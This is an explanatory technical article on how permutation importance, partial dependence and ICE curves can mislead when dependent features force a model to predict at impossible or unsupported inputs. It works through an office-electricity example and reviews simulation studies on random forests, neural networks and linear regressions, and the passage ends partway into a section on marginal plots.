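# How permutation and partial-dependence explanations go wrong when they evaluate a model away from its training data

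## How replacing feature values explains a model

Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation curves are methods for explaining a trained prediction model. An analyst takes real observations, replaces the values of one input variable (a feature) with other values, runs the model on the altered observations and records how its output changes. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, so the methods work on random forests, neural networks and almost any other prediction model. Their shared weakness is that an altered observation, or artificial point, may describe a person or a day that could not exist, and the explanation then depends on whatever the model predicts for it.

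Analysts need these methods because many models now in common use are hard to interpret directly. In a linear regression, an analyst can read a feature's effect off its coefficient. But a random forest averages the output of many decision trees, and a neural network combines a large number of weights, few of which mean anything individually. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution as manipulating data and "probing" the model. Probing is easy because, as *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) points out, anyone with the model can compute what a different input would do to a prediction, whereas finding out what it would do in the world ordinarily requires new data. The methods are also popular because they take little computation, need no tuning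 and leave the model unchanged, according to *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019).

All the arithmetic uses one invented example. A model predicts an office's daily electricity use from the outdoor temperature $T$ and the number of hours $H$ the heating or cooling ran. Its formula is $f(T,H) = 2 + H(1 + T/20)$, which is a fixed 2 kWh plus an amount per running hour that grows with the temperature.

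| Day | Temperature $T$ (°C) | Running hours $H$ | Electricity used (kWh) | Prediction (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 30 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 40 | 8 | 25 | 26 |

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, and analysts have since extended it to models of every kind. They first compute the model's average error on a dataset. Then they shuffle the values of one feature among the observations, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place, and compute the average error again. The importance of the feature is the rise in error. In the form that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use, the importance of feature $j$ is

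$$\hat\nu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of observations, $y_i$ the outcome of observation $i$, $x_i$ its features and $L$ the loss, meaning any measure of how far a prediction misses. The symbol $x_i^{\pi,j}$ stands for observation $i$ after the shuffle $\pi$ has given it some other observation's value of feature $j$.

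The loss in this example is the absolute difference in kWh between the predicted and actual values. Every prediction in the table is off by 1, so the original error is 1. The shuffle swaps the values of days A and B, while C receives D's value, D receives E's and E receives C's. The next table applies this shuffle to the running hours alone and then to the temperatures alone, starting from the original data each time.

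| Day | Shuffled $H$ | Prediction | Error | Shuffled $T$ | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 22 | 14 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Mean | | | 11.4 | | | 2.2 |

Running hours therefore have an importance of 11.4 − 1 = 10.4 kWh, and temperature an importance of 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 kWh.

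A different shuffle would give different numbers. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, go further and average over every way of giving one observation's value to another:

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k\neq i} L\big(y_k, f(x_{i,j},\, x_{k,-j})\big)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ in observation $i$, and $x_{k,-j}$ is the values of all the other features in observation $k$. The five days allow 20 such pairings. Their mean error is 8.8 when the running hours are switched and 4.7 when the temperatures are, so the importances become 7.8 and 3.7. Running hours still rank first, but the single shuffle had exaggerated their lead considerably. Fisher and colleagues prefer to divide the switched error by the original error instead of subtracting.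 On that scale, 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the model's error unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the error.

Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy, which can differ from how much it contributes to the predictions. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise, all unrelated to the outcome. The model overfitted and used several of them. Permutation importance correctly rated all 20 as irrelevant on fresh test data, because none of them helped the model predict the outcome there.

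### Partial dependence and ICE curves

An importance score has a size but no direction. To find out whether predictions rise or fall with a feature, an analyst sets the feature to a chosen value $v$ in every observation, keeps everything else as observed, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a series of values. The result is the partial dependence (PD) function, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001:

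$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{v,j})$$

with $x_i^{v,j}$ for observation $i$ once its feature $j$ has the value $v$. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging and drawing one curve per observation, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(v) = f(x_i^{v,j})$$

PD is the average of the ICE curves, so one table can show both. In the office example, each row holds one day's running hours fixed and sets the temperature to each of the five recorded values in turn.

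| Day | $T=0$ | $T=10$ | $T=20$ | $T=30$ | $T=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($H=8$) | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| B ($H=2$) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C ($H=0$) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D ($H=2$) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| E ($H=8$) | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| PD | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The first five rows are the ICE curves. The PD curve in the last row rises by 2 kWh for every 10 degrees, which hides the flat curve for day C and the steep ones for days A and E. The slopes differ because the two features interact in this model, which means the effect of temperature depends on how long the equipment ran.

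Interactions between features can hide a feature's effect in a PD curve. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature when a second was zero or above, and fell just as steeply when the second was below zero. The PD curve of a boosted-tree model fitted to these data was almost flat, as if the first feature did not matter. The model's ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

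The diagonal of the table, from 10 at top left to 26 at bottom right, shows the model's predictions for the five recorded days. Most of the other cells show predictions for combinations of feature values that no recorded day had. For instance, the PD value of 10 kWh at 20 degrees is an average that includes two imaginary days on which the equipment ran for eight hours. On the one real day at 20 degrees, the equipment never ran and the model predicted 2 kWh.

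### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

The joint distribution of a set of features is the probability of each combination of their values. In the office table, each of the five observed pairs of temperature and running hours has probability 1/5, and any other pair has probability 0. A marginal distribution describes one feature on its own. Running hours are 8 with probability 2/5, 2 with probability 2/5 and 0 with probability 1/5. A conditional distribution describes one feature once the others are known. When the equipment ran for eight hours, the temperature was 0 or 40 degrees with equal probability, and when the temperature was 40 degrees, the equipment always ran for eight hours.

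Two features are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, which means that every joint probability is the product of the two marginal probabilities. Temperature and running hours are not independent in the office data. If they were, a day at 20 degrees with eight running hours would have a probability of 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/25, but the data contain no such day.

Shuffling preserves each feature's marginal distribution but not the joint distribution. The shuffled column holds the same five numbers, but each is now paired at random with the other feature's values, as though the features were independent. PD similarly combines each chosen temperature with the running hours of all five days. The five temperatures and five days make 25 combinations, 16 of which match no real day. In the shuffle worked out above, none of the ten artificial points matched a real day. If the analyst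 had redrawn the running hours from their conditional distribution given the temperature, every day would have received its own value back.

PD at a given temperature therefore generally differs from the average prediction for days that really have that temperature. Kronseder notes in *PDP and Correlated Features* that the two agree when the features are independent. In the office table, however, PD at 20 degrees is 10 kWh, while the average prediction for days at that temperature is 2 kWh.

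Analysts often check for dependence between features with the correlation coefficient, which would miss it in this table. Pearson's coefficient, the usual one, measures how closely two features follow a straight line. Its numerator is found by multiplying each day's two deviations from the mean and adding up the products. The temperatures deviate from their mean of 20 degrees by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the running hours deviate from their mean of 4 by 4, −2, −4, −2 and 4. The products sum to −80 + 20 + 0 − 20 + 80 = 0, so the correlation is exactly zero, although the temperature completely determines the running hours. Equipment that runs in both cold and hot weather produces a U-shaped relation, and the products from the two arms of the U cancel. Spearman's rank correlation, which detects any relation that consistently rises or consistently falls, is also zero here.

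Molnar and colleagues show the same failure on a larger dataset. Two strongly dependent features had a correlation close to zero, and a significance test based on Pearson's coefficient did not detect the dependence, but a test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also captures nonlinear relations, did. They advise using at least one such measure alongside the correlation, and plotting the data when there are few enough features.

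### Impossible inputs, data support and extrapolation

Sex and pregnancy are a clear everyday example of dependent features. In a hypothetical medical dataset of 100 women and 100 men, ten of the women are pregnant. To measure the importance of pregnancy, an analyst shuffles that column without regard to sex. The column still contains ten pregnancies, but on average five of them now fall on men. Hooker and Mentch observe that, with equal numbers of each sex, the importance score depends on the model's response to pregnant men as often as to pregnant women.

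Other datasets yield similar oddities. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children. Mase and colleagues list people who finished high school before they were born, and patients whose systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, is below the diastolic one. They distinguish logically or physically impossible inputs from those that are merely very unlikely, such as a defendant with the youngest age in the data and the largest number of earlier arrests. The unlikely inputs may well be the most troublesome in practice because, while a rule can catch impossible cases such as a pregnant man, none marks the point at which a combination of age and arrests becomes too strange to use.

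Data support is the region of input space where training data are reasonably dense, and extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside it. This definition has to be imprecise because, as Mase and colleagues point out, algorithms can flag unusual points but nobody can reliably say exactly where the support of a distribution ends. Goldstein and colleagues are stricter and count every point of an ICE curve except the observed one as an extrapolation. That seems too strict for small changes, because raising one day's temperature by half a degree gives a day much like many others in any sizeable dataset. Their warning about large numbers of features is more convincing: observations become sparser as features are added, so a larger share of possible inputs has no data nearby.

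With two or more features, a model can extrapolate even when each feature's value is well within its observed range. Goldstein and colleagues built a dataset in which two features each ranged from −1 to 1 but were never both positive. Each feature alone takes values across its whole range, but a quarter of the square that the two features span is empty. To show such gaps, they mark the real observation on each ICE curve. Where a long stretch of the curves has no marks, the model had no data to learn from, and its predictions there depend largely on the type of model.

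Molnar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why artificial points fall outside the data support. One is that replacing a feature's value breaks its dependence on other features. Both values are then ordinary on their own but strange in combination, as with eight running hours on a mild day. This can happen whether the new values come from a shuffle, from quantiles or from an evenly spaced grid.

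The other reason is that the new value may be one the feature seldom or never takes, which can happen even when all features are independent. Suppose most incomes in a dataset are below 100,000 and one is 5 million. If a grid has 20 evenly spaced values from the lowest income to the highest, nearly all of them will fall in the gap below 5 million, where the dataset has no incomes. In the office data, a grid of running hours in steps of two would include 4 and 6, which don't occur on any day.

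Permutation importance can create unrealistic combinations of feature values, but shuffling never introduces a value that the feature did not already have. PD and ICE curves drawn over an even grid can do both. Using observed values instead of a grid would avoid incomes that fall in gaps in the data, but it would not prevent impossible combinations such as pregnant men.

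## Where the artificial points fall and what models predict there

### How far shuffling moves the points

When two features rise and fall together, the training points lie in a narrow band along a diagonal. Shuffling one feature scatters the points over the whole square around that band, including two corners that contain no training data. The number of points that land in those corners depends on the strength of the correlation, and is easy to calculate for normally distributed features.

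Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. Plain distance from the centre is a poor measure of how unusual a point is, because a step of two units along the band leads to a common point, while a step of two units across it leads to a nearly impossible one. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread in that direction. For two such features its square is

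$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Each value in the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) is ordinary on its own, at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the squared distance is 2.4 for the first point and 45 for the second. With two normal features, the fraction of real points with a squared distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so only about one real observation in six billion would be as far out as (1.5, −1.5).

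The mean over all points follows from the same formula. Both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ average 1, before and after the shuffle. The product $x_1x_2$ averages $\rho$ in the real data and 0 after the shuffle, which makes the features independent. The mean squared distance is therefore

$$\frac{2-2\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} = 2 \;\text{ for real points,} \qquad \frac{2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2}{1-0.81} \approx 10.5 \;\text{ for shuffled points.}$$

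The ellipse $D^2 = 9.21$ contains 99% of the real data, since $e^{-9.21/2} = 0.01$. The share of shuffled points outside it is easier to calculate after rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ runs along the band and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ runs across it. Then $D^2 = u^2/1.9 + v^2/0.1$, where 1.9 and 0.1 are the variances of $u$ and $v$ in the real data. Shuffling gives both a variance of 1, which makes the cloud about three times too wide across the band. At $u = 0$, a shuffled point is outside the ellipse when $v$ is above 0.96 or below −0.96, which happens 34% of the time. The ellipse narrows as $u$ moves away from 0, and averaging over all values of $u$ puts 35% of shuffled points outside it.

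| Correlation | Mean $D^2$ after shuffling | Share outside the 99% ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100.5 | 77% |

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) drew 100 points from this distribution at a correlation of 0.9 and plotted them before and after a shuffle. Many of the shuffled points landed in the upper-left and lower-right corners, far from any training point.

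With more than two features, pairwise correlations can understate how far shuffling moves points from the data. For $p$ features, the mean squared distance after shuffling one of them is $p + 2R^2/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of that feature's variance that a linear regression on all the others explains. If ten features all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the other nine together explain 45% of each feature's variance, while any one of them alone explains only 25%.

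The Mahalanobis distance is also limited, because it accounts only for linear dependence. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) simulated two features as the sine and cosine of a random angle, so every real point lies on a circle and the correlation is zero. Shuffling one feature moves points into the empty middle of the circle and towards the corners of the square around it, yet the mean squared distance stays at exactly 2. The table above therefore applies only to normal or nearly normal data.

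### Trees reach into the empty corners from both sides

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) tested what models predict in the empty corners by simulating an outcome simple enough that they knew the right answer everywhere. Their paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, is the extended version of the one by Hooker and Mentch. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $x_2$ had no effect. Both features were distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. To make them dependent, the researchers used a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9, which means they drew two correlated normal variables and converted each to its percentile. They trained a random forest on 200 such points and repeated the simulation 100 times.

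A map of correct predictions would have vertical contour lines, because only $x_1$ matters. The forests' contours were nearly vertical among the training points but diagonal outside them, so the predictions there also changed with $x_2$. Permutation importance used points across the entire square, so much of the score for $x_2$ came from places where the forests were wrong.

The cause is how a decision tree makes predictions. A tree cuts the input space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each leaf. Every leaf contains some training points, so no leaf can lie entirely inside an empty corner. The leaf that covers the bottom-right corner, where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ small, must extend left or up to reach the band of data. If it extends left along the bottom edge, it takes in points where both features are small, and the tree predicts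 a low outcome. If it extends up along the right edge, it takes in points where both are large, and the tree predicts a high one. The high prediction is correct here, but a forest averages trees of both kinds, so its prediction is too low.

A forest of two trees shows the effect. Suppose the training points are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with $y = x_1$. The first tree splits at $x_1 = 0.5$ and the second at $x_2 = 0.5$. Each predicts 0.25 for the lower half of the data and 0.75 for the upper half, so they agree on every training point. At (0.9, 0.9) the forest predicts 0.75. At (0.9, 0.1) the first tree still predicts 0.75, but the second predicts 0.25, so the forest's average is 0.5. Changing $x_2$ has moved the prediction by 0.25 even though $x_2$ is irrelevant. Changing $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0.1 instead would move the prediction by 0.5 in a forest that split only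 on $x_1$, but here it moves it by 0.25, the same amount as changing $x_2$.

Real forests contain many trees of the second kind because the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split. When $x_1$ isn't in the subset, the tree splits on $x_2$ instead and loses little accuracy, since the two features are nearly interchangeable in the data.

Hooker and colleagues explain the same thing through "potential nearest neighbours". The prediction of a tree at a point $x$ is a weighted average of the training outcomes,

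$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/|L(x)| & \text{if observation } i \text{ is in } L(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of training observations in the same leaf as $x$. The potential nearest neighbours of $x$ are all the observations that could share a leaf with it in some tree. An observation qualifies if a rectangle can contain both it and $x$ without taking in many other observations. When the data fill the square evenly, any rectangle that reaches far from $x$ takes in many points, so the potential neighbours are close by and have similar feature values. From the empty corner, though, a rectangle can cross a large area and just touch the band, at almost any place along it. Almost any training point may therefore be a neighbour, including points that differ greatly from $x$ in both features.

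Foote and Krizanc call the training points in the same leaf as an artificial point its "leaf community." They measure how much a forest is extrapolating by the average distance between the point and its leaf community.

A forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they can't fall outside the range of those outcomes. This limits how wrong a forest can be. Other flexible models can predict values outside that range.

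### Neural networks disagree with one another

Hooker and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks, each with one layer of 20 hidden nodes, on data of the same kind. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions rose sharply away from the training points. They suspect this is related to the wild swings that high-degree polynomials make outside the range of their data.

This disagreement raises importance scores even if the networks are right on average. Suppose a network's prediction at some artificial point equals the correct value plus an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$ across networks. The squared loss at that point is then higher by $s^2$ on average, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once squared. This alone would give a positive importance score to a feature with no influence on the outcome.

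The ICE curves for these models followed the true relation reasonably well near the training data. Beyond the data, the forests' curves were consistently biased, while the networks' curves mainly varied from one training run to the next.

Zhu and Apley measured how much this matters for a single analysis. They simulated 100 datasets of 200 observations each and trained one network on each dataset. The two features stayed very close to the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, so both features contributed almost equally. A network that had learned the formula exactly would have a permutation importance of 0.41 for $x_1$ and 0.43 for $x_2$, after taking the square root to match the outcome's units. The 100 networks averaged 0.47 and 0.51, which is somewhat too high, as expected from the argument about squared errors, but in about the right proportion.

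Individual networks were much less reliable. The standard deviations across networks were 0.13 and 0.19, and in the most extreme case the scores were 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0.93 for $x_2$. An analyst with only that network would have concluded that $x_2$ matters more than four times as much as $x_1$. Zhu and Apley also computed importance scores that need predictions only close to the data. The permutation scores varied two to four times as much as these scores, relative to the average of each.

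The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. In cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the same data, the networks explained nearly as much of the variance as the noise allowed, about 97%. Held-out data lie in the same band as the training data, so accuracy on them does not show how accurate the networks are in the corners.

### Linear models continue their plane

A linear regression fits a flat plane to the band of data and extends it in every direction. It extrapolates into the empty corners like any other model, but its predictions there follow from the same few coefficients that fit the data. Theorem 1 of Hooker and colleagues gives the consequences exactly. Let $f(x) = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_j \hat\beta_j x_j$ be a model fitted by least squares, let the loss be squared error, and let $s_j^2 = \frac1N\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$ be the variance of feature $j$ in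 the data. The permutation importance of feature $j$, averaged over all possible shuffles, is

$$E_\pi[\hat\nu_j] = 2\hat\beta_j^2 s_j^2$$

(The theorem in the paper uses the sum of the losses over the observations, which is $N$ times this.)

To derive it, write $e_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ for the model's error on observation $i$, and $x_{ij}^{\pi}$ for the value that the shuffle gives it. The shuffle changes the prediction by $\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}^\pi - x_{ij})$ and nothing else, so the squared loss rises by

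$$\big(e_i + \hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})\big)^2 - e_i^2 = \hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})^2 + 2e_i\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})$$

Over all shuffles, $x_{ij}^\pi$ takes every value in the column equally often, so its average is $\bar x_j$ and the last term averages $2e_i\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)$. This sums to zero over the observations because the errors of a least-squares fit sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the other term, $(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^\pi)^2$ averages $(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2 + s_j^2$ over the shuffles, and the mean of that over the observations is $2s_j^2$.

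The result does not depend on the correlation between features. By the same theorem, the PD curve is a straight line with slope $\hat\beta_j$, and the ICE curves are parallel lines with the same slope. Dependence between features can still do some harm indirectly by making the coefficients harder to estimate, but the explanation accurately reflects the fitted coefficients.

An explanation can describe a model accurately even where the model is wrong. In these simulations, the plane is correct in the corners because the researchers generated the outcome from a plane. With real data, an analyst usually can't know whether the relation stays linear where there are no observations.

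The theorem also stops applying once a regression includes products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with the product of every pair of features to the Boston Housing data, which record house values and 13 features for 506 areas. It explained 92% of the variance on held-out data, making it the most accurate of the three models they kept. Yet shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its error by about 220, and shuffling the crime rate raised it by about 95. The variance of the house values is only 84, so on the shuffled data the model was far less accurate than predicting the average value for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle to values that fitted the other features, both increases fell below 1.

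A likely reason is that 13 features give 78 pairwise products, and the model had to estimate 92 coefficients from about 400 observations. Large terms with opposite signs can cancel throughout the observed data but stop cancelling when a shuffle breaks the pattern. This fits a warning by Molnar and colleagues that extrapolation is most misleading in models that rely on interactions. The random forest on the same data was hardly affected, as expected of a model whose predictions can't leave the range of the observed outcomes. The neural network fell in between, and its score for highway access was about four times as high under the ordinary shuffle as under the restricted one.

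### A simulation with ten features

To see how extrapolation changes a ranking, Hooker and colleagues generated outcomes from a linear formula with ten features:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose dependence follows a Gaussian copula. The theorem gives the importance each feature would have if a model learned the formula perfectly. Ranks run from least to most important.

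| Feature | Coefficient | Importance | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8, tied (average 6) |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

The researchers trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on datasets of 2,000 observations and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. With a correlation of zero, all three types of model recovered the correct order, including the tie among the first five features. With a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regressions did. The forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both overtake $x_9$, they take ranks 8 and 9 instead of averaging 6.

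The two-tree example can't fully explain this result. In that example, one feature lost credit to the other. Such losses should balance out when both features have the same effect, but here both gained. Hooker and colleagues attribute the joint gain to how trees choose their splits. Features that move together reinforce each other's effect on the outcome. By the formula above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together account for about 21% of the outcome's variance when they are independent and about 33% when their correlation is 0.9. Training selects the splits that reduce the error most, so trees split on this pair more often when the two are correlated.

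The PD curves are consistent with this. A forest tends to flatten a feature's effect near the edges of the data, where its leaves average over a range of values. It appeared to flatten the effect of $x_1$ less when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. The other features' curves stayed as flat as before, so the effect of $x_1$ grew relative to theirs. In neural networks, correlation mostly made the PD curve vary more between simulations.

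More data reduced the error but did not always remove it. In a second version of the simulation, the researchers lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should share ranks 3 to 5 with $x_8$, with an average rank of 4. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of observations from 100 to 5,000. In small datasets, even weak correlations lifted the pair above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The effect was strongest for the importance score built into random forest software, which tests each tree on the observations left out when that tree was grown. With weak correlations, the error disappeared as the data grew. With strong correlations, the pair's average rank came down but never fell below 5, which isn't surprising, because more observations make the band denser without filling the corners.

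Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with 2,000 observations and different software, and their results matched the original for forests but not for networks. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests' importance scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were again too high, while the scores from the networks and linear regressions stayed close to their values for independent features. The networks' mean squared error was about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, so they had learned the linear formula almost perfectly where there were data and apparently continued it outside. The forests' error was about twelve times as large. The instability of neural networks therefore seems to depend on how an analyst trains them and on how simple the true relation is.

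### Earlier findings on random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) reported problems with importance scores in random forests long before these simulations. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, they simulated five features that had nothing to do with the outcome or with each other. One was continuous and the others had between 2 and 20 categories. The permutation importance of all five averaged about zero, as it should, but it varied more for features with more categories. In a single analysis, a useless feature with 20 categories could easily come out as important. The features were independent, so extrapolation into empty corners can't have caused this problem.

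Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that random forests overstate the importance of correlated features. They explained that trees are more likely to split on these features, and that shuffling a feature without regard to the others further inflates the importance scores of correlated ones.

*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) clarified the preference for correlated features in choosing splits. It used a linear formula with twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. One of those four, $x_4$, had a coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, because it moved with three features that did have an effect. A tree evaluates each feature on its own at the first split,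 so $x_4$ looks like an excellent predictor there. It looks better than $x_5$, which had a coefficient of −5 but a correlation of only −0.36 with the outcome. The forests gave $x_4$ more importance than the uncorrelated features with coefficients of zero.

The gap narrowed when each split had eight candidate features instead of three, because $x_4$ then competed more often with the features it was a proxy for. When none of the twelve features had any effect, the correlated ones gained almost nothing, so correlation mainly magnifies an effect that exists somewhere in the group.

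Nicodemus and colleagues were reluctant to call the extra importance a bias. Whether a high score is misleading depends on what researchers want to know. In a genetic study, a marker with no effect of its own may sit close to the variant that causes a disease, and a high score for the marker then helps researchers find the right stretch of DNA.

Hooker and colleagues separate two effects of dependence between features. The first would exist even if the analyst knew the true function. Shuffling treats each feature as able to change while the others stay fixed, and whether that makes sense depends on the purpose of the analysis. The second effect is an error in the score. The fitted model differs from the true function in the corners without training data, so its score differs from what the same calculation would give for the true function. The ten-feature simulation isolates this error because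 the theorem gives the true function's score.

Not every comparison in the literature isolates the effect of evaluating a model away from its training data. Foote and Krizanc trained forests on 500 observations with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. They compared ordinary permutation importance with conditional importance, which replaces a feature only with values that fit the other features. The two scores were similar for the independent features, but the ordinary score was much higher for the correlated pair. It was also much higher for the sine and cosine features, so the gap doesn't require linear correlation.

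Part of the gap between ordinary and conditional importance comes from how the two scores are defined. Zhu and Apley show that for a known linear function of standardised features, ordinary importance is $2\beta^2$ whatever the correlation, while conditional importance is $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$ when the feature has a single correlated partner. At a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary score is therefore 2.3 times the conditional one even with no extrapolation error. Foote and Krizanc, however, treat the conditional score as the truth and the gap as inflation caused by extrapolation.

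### The distortion needs both dependence and a flexible model

Hooker and colleagues conclude that permutation methods mislead badly only when an analyst uses a flexible model with dependent features. In their ten-feature simulation, forests and networks ranked the features correctly when all of them were independent, but got the order wrong when features were correlated. Linear regressions ranked them correctly even at a correlation of 0.9. Flexible models and dependent features are very often combined in practice, because analysts choose flexible models for large observational datasets, whose features are rarely independent.

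However, the combination doesn't always cause a large error. Zhu and Apley compared three flexible models on 10,000 simulated observations with four features. The outcome depended on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but not on $x_4$. The important correlation was between $x_2$ and $x_3$, at 0.9. The table gives the square root of each feature's permutation importance, next to the value that follows from the true formula.

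| Feature | True formula | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| $x_2$ | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| $x_3$ | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The neural network's scores were close to correct for every feature. The forest's score was about 19% too low for $x_2$ and about 23% too high for $x_3$, which reversed their order. The boosted trees had smaller errors in the same direction. As in the two-tree example, one correlated feature's score was inflated while the other's was reduced, so dependence does not always inflate the scores of all the features involved.

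The three models were equally accurate in cross-validation, each explaining about 97% of the variance. Zhu and Apley then tested them on new data in which all four features were independent, so many points fell outside the original band. The boosted trees and especially the forest predicted these points much less accurately than the network. On the Boston data, however, a forest was the safest of the three models, so the two results together suggest that no type of model extrapolates well in general.

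Errors in ranking matter most when analysts use the ranking to discard features. A common procedure trains a forest, drops the least important features, retrains on the rest and repeats. Hooker and colleagues point out that in a case like their simulation, this procedure would keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ and drop features that matter more. An analyst could be left with strongly correlated features that each add little to the others.

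## Effect curves under dependence: partial dependence, marginal plots and accumulated local effects

Predictions in the empty corners distort effect curves as well as importance scores. A PD value is a plain average over the observations, so an impossible day counts as much as a real one. In the office example, only one of the five predictions behind the PD value at 20 degrees is for a day that occurred, and it gets the same one-fifth weight as the other four.

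When features depend strongly on one another, predictions made away from the training data can outnumber those made near it at every point of the curve. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, shows how this can hide an effect. She simulated 2,000 observations of two features with a correlation of −0.9 and trained a random forest on them. In the true formula, the outcome rose on average by 0.5 for each unit of the second feature. The forest's ICE curves rose slightly near the real observations and fell elsewhere. The short rising stretches were in different places for different observations, so most curves were falling at any given value, and the PD curve was almost flat.

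### The marginal plot

The most direct way to exclude unsupported predictions is to average only over observations that already have roughly the chosen value. The result is the marginal plot, or M plot:

$$M_j(v) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_j = v\big], \qquad \hat M_j(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{i\in N(v)} f(x_i^{v,j})$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of observations whose feature $j$ is close to $v$. The name comes from Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, who warn that some software uses "marginal plot" for PD curves. The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* calls the M plot a local-dependence profile.

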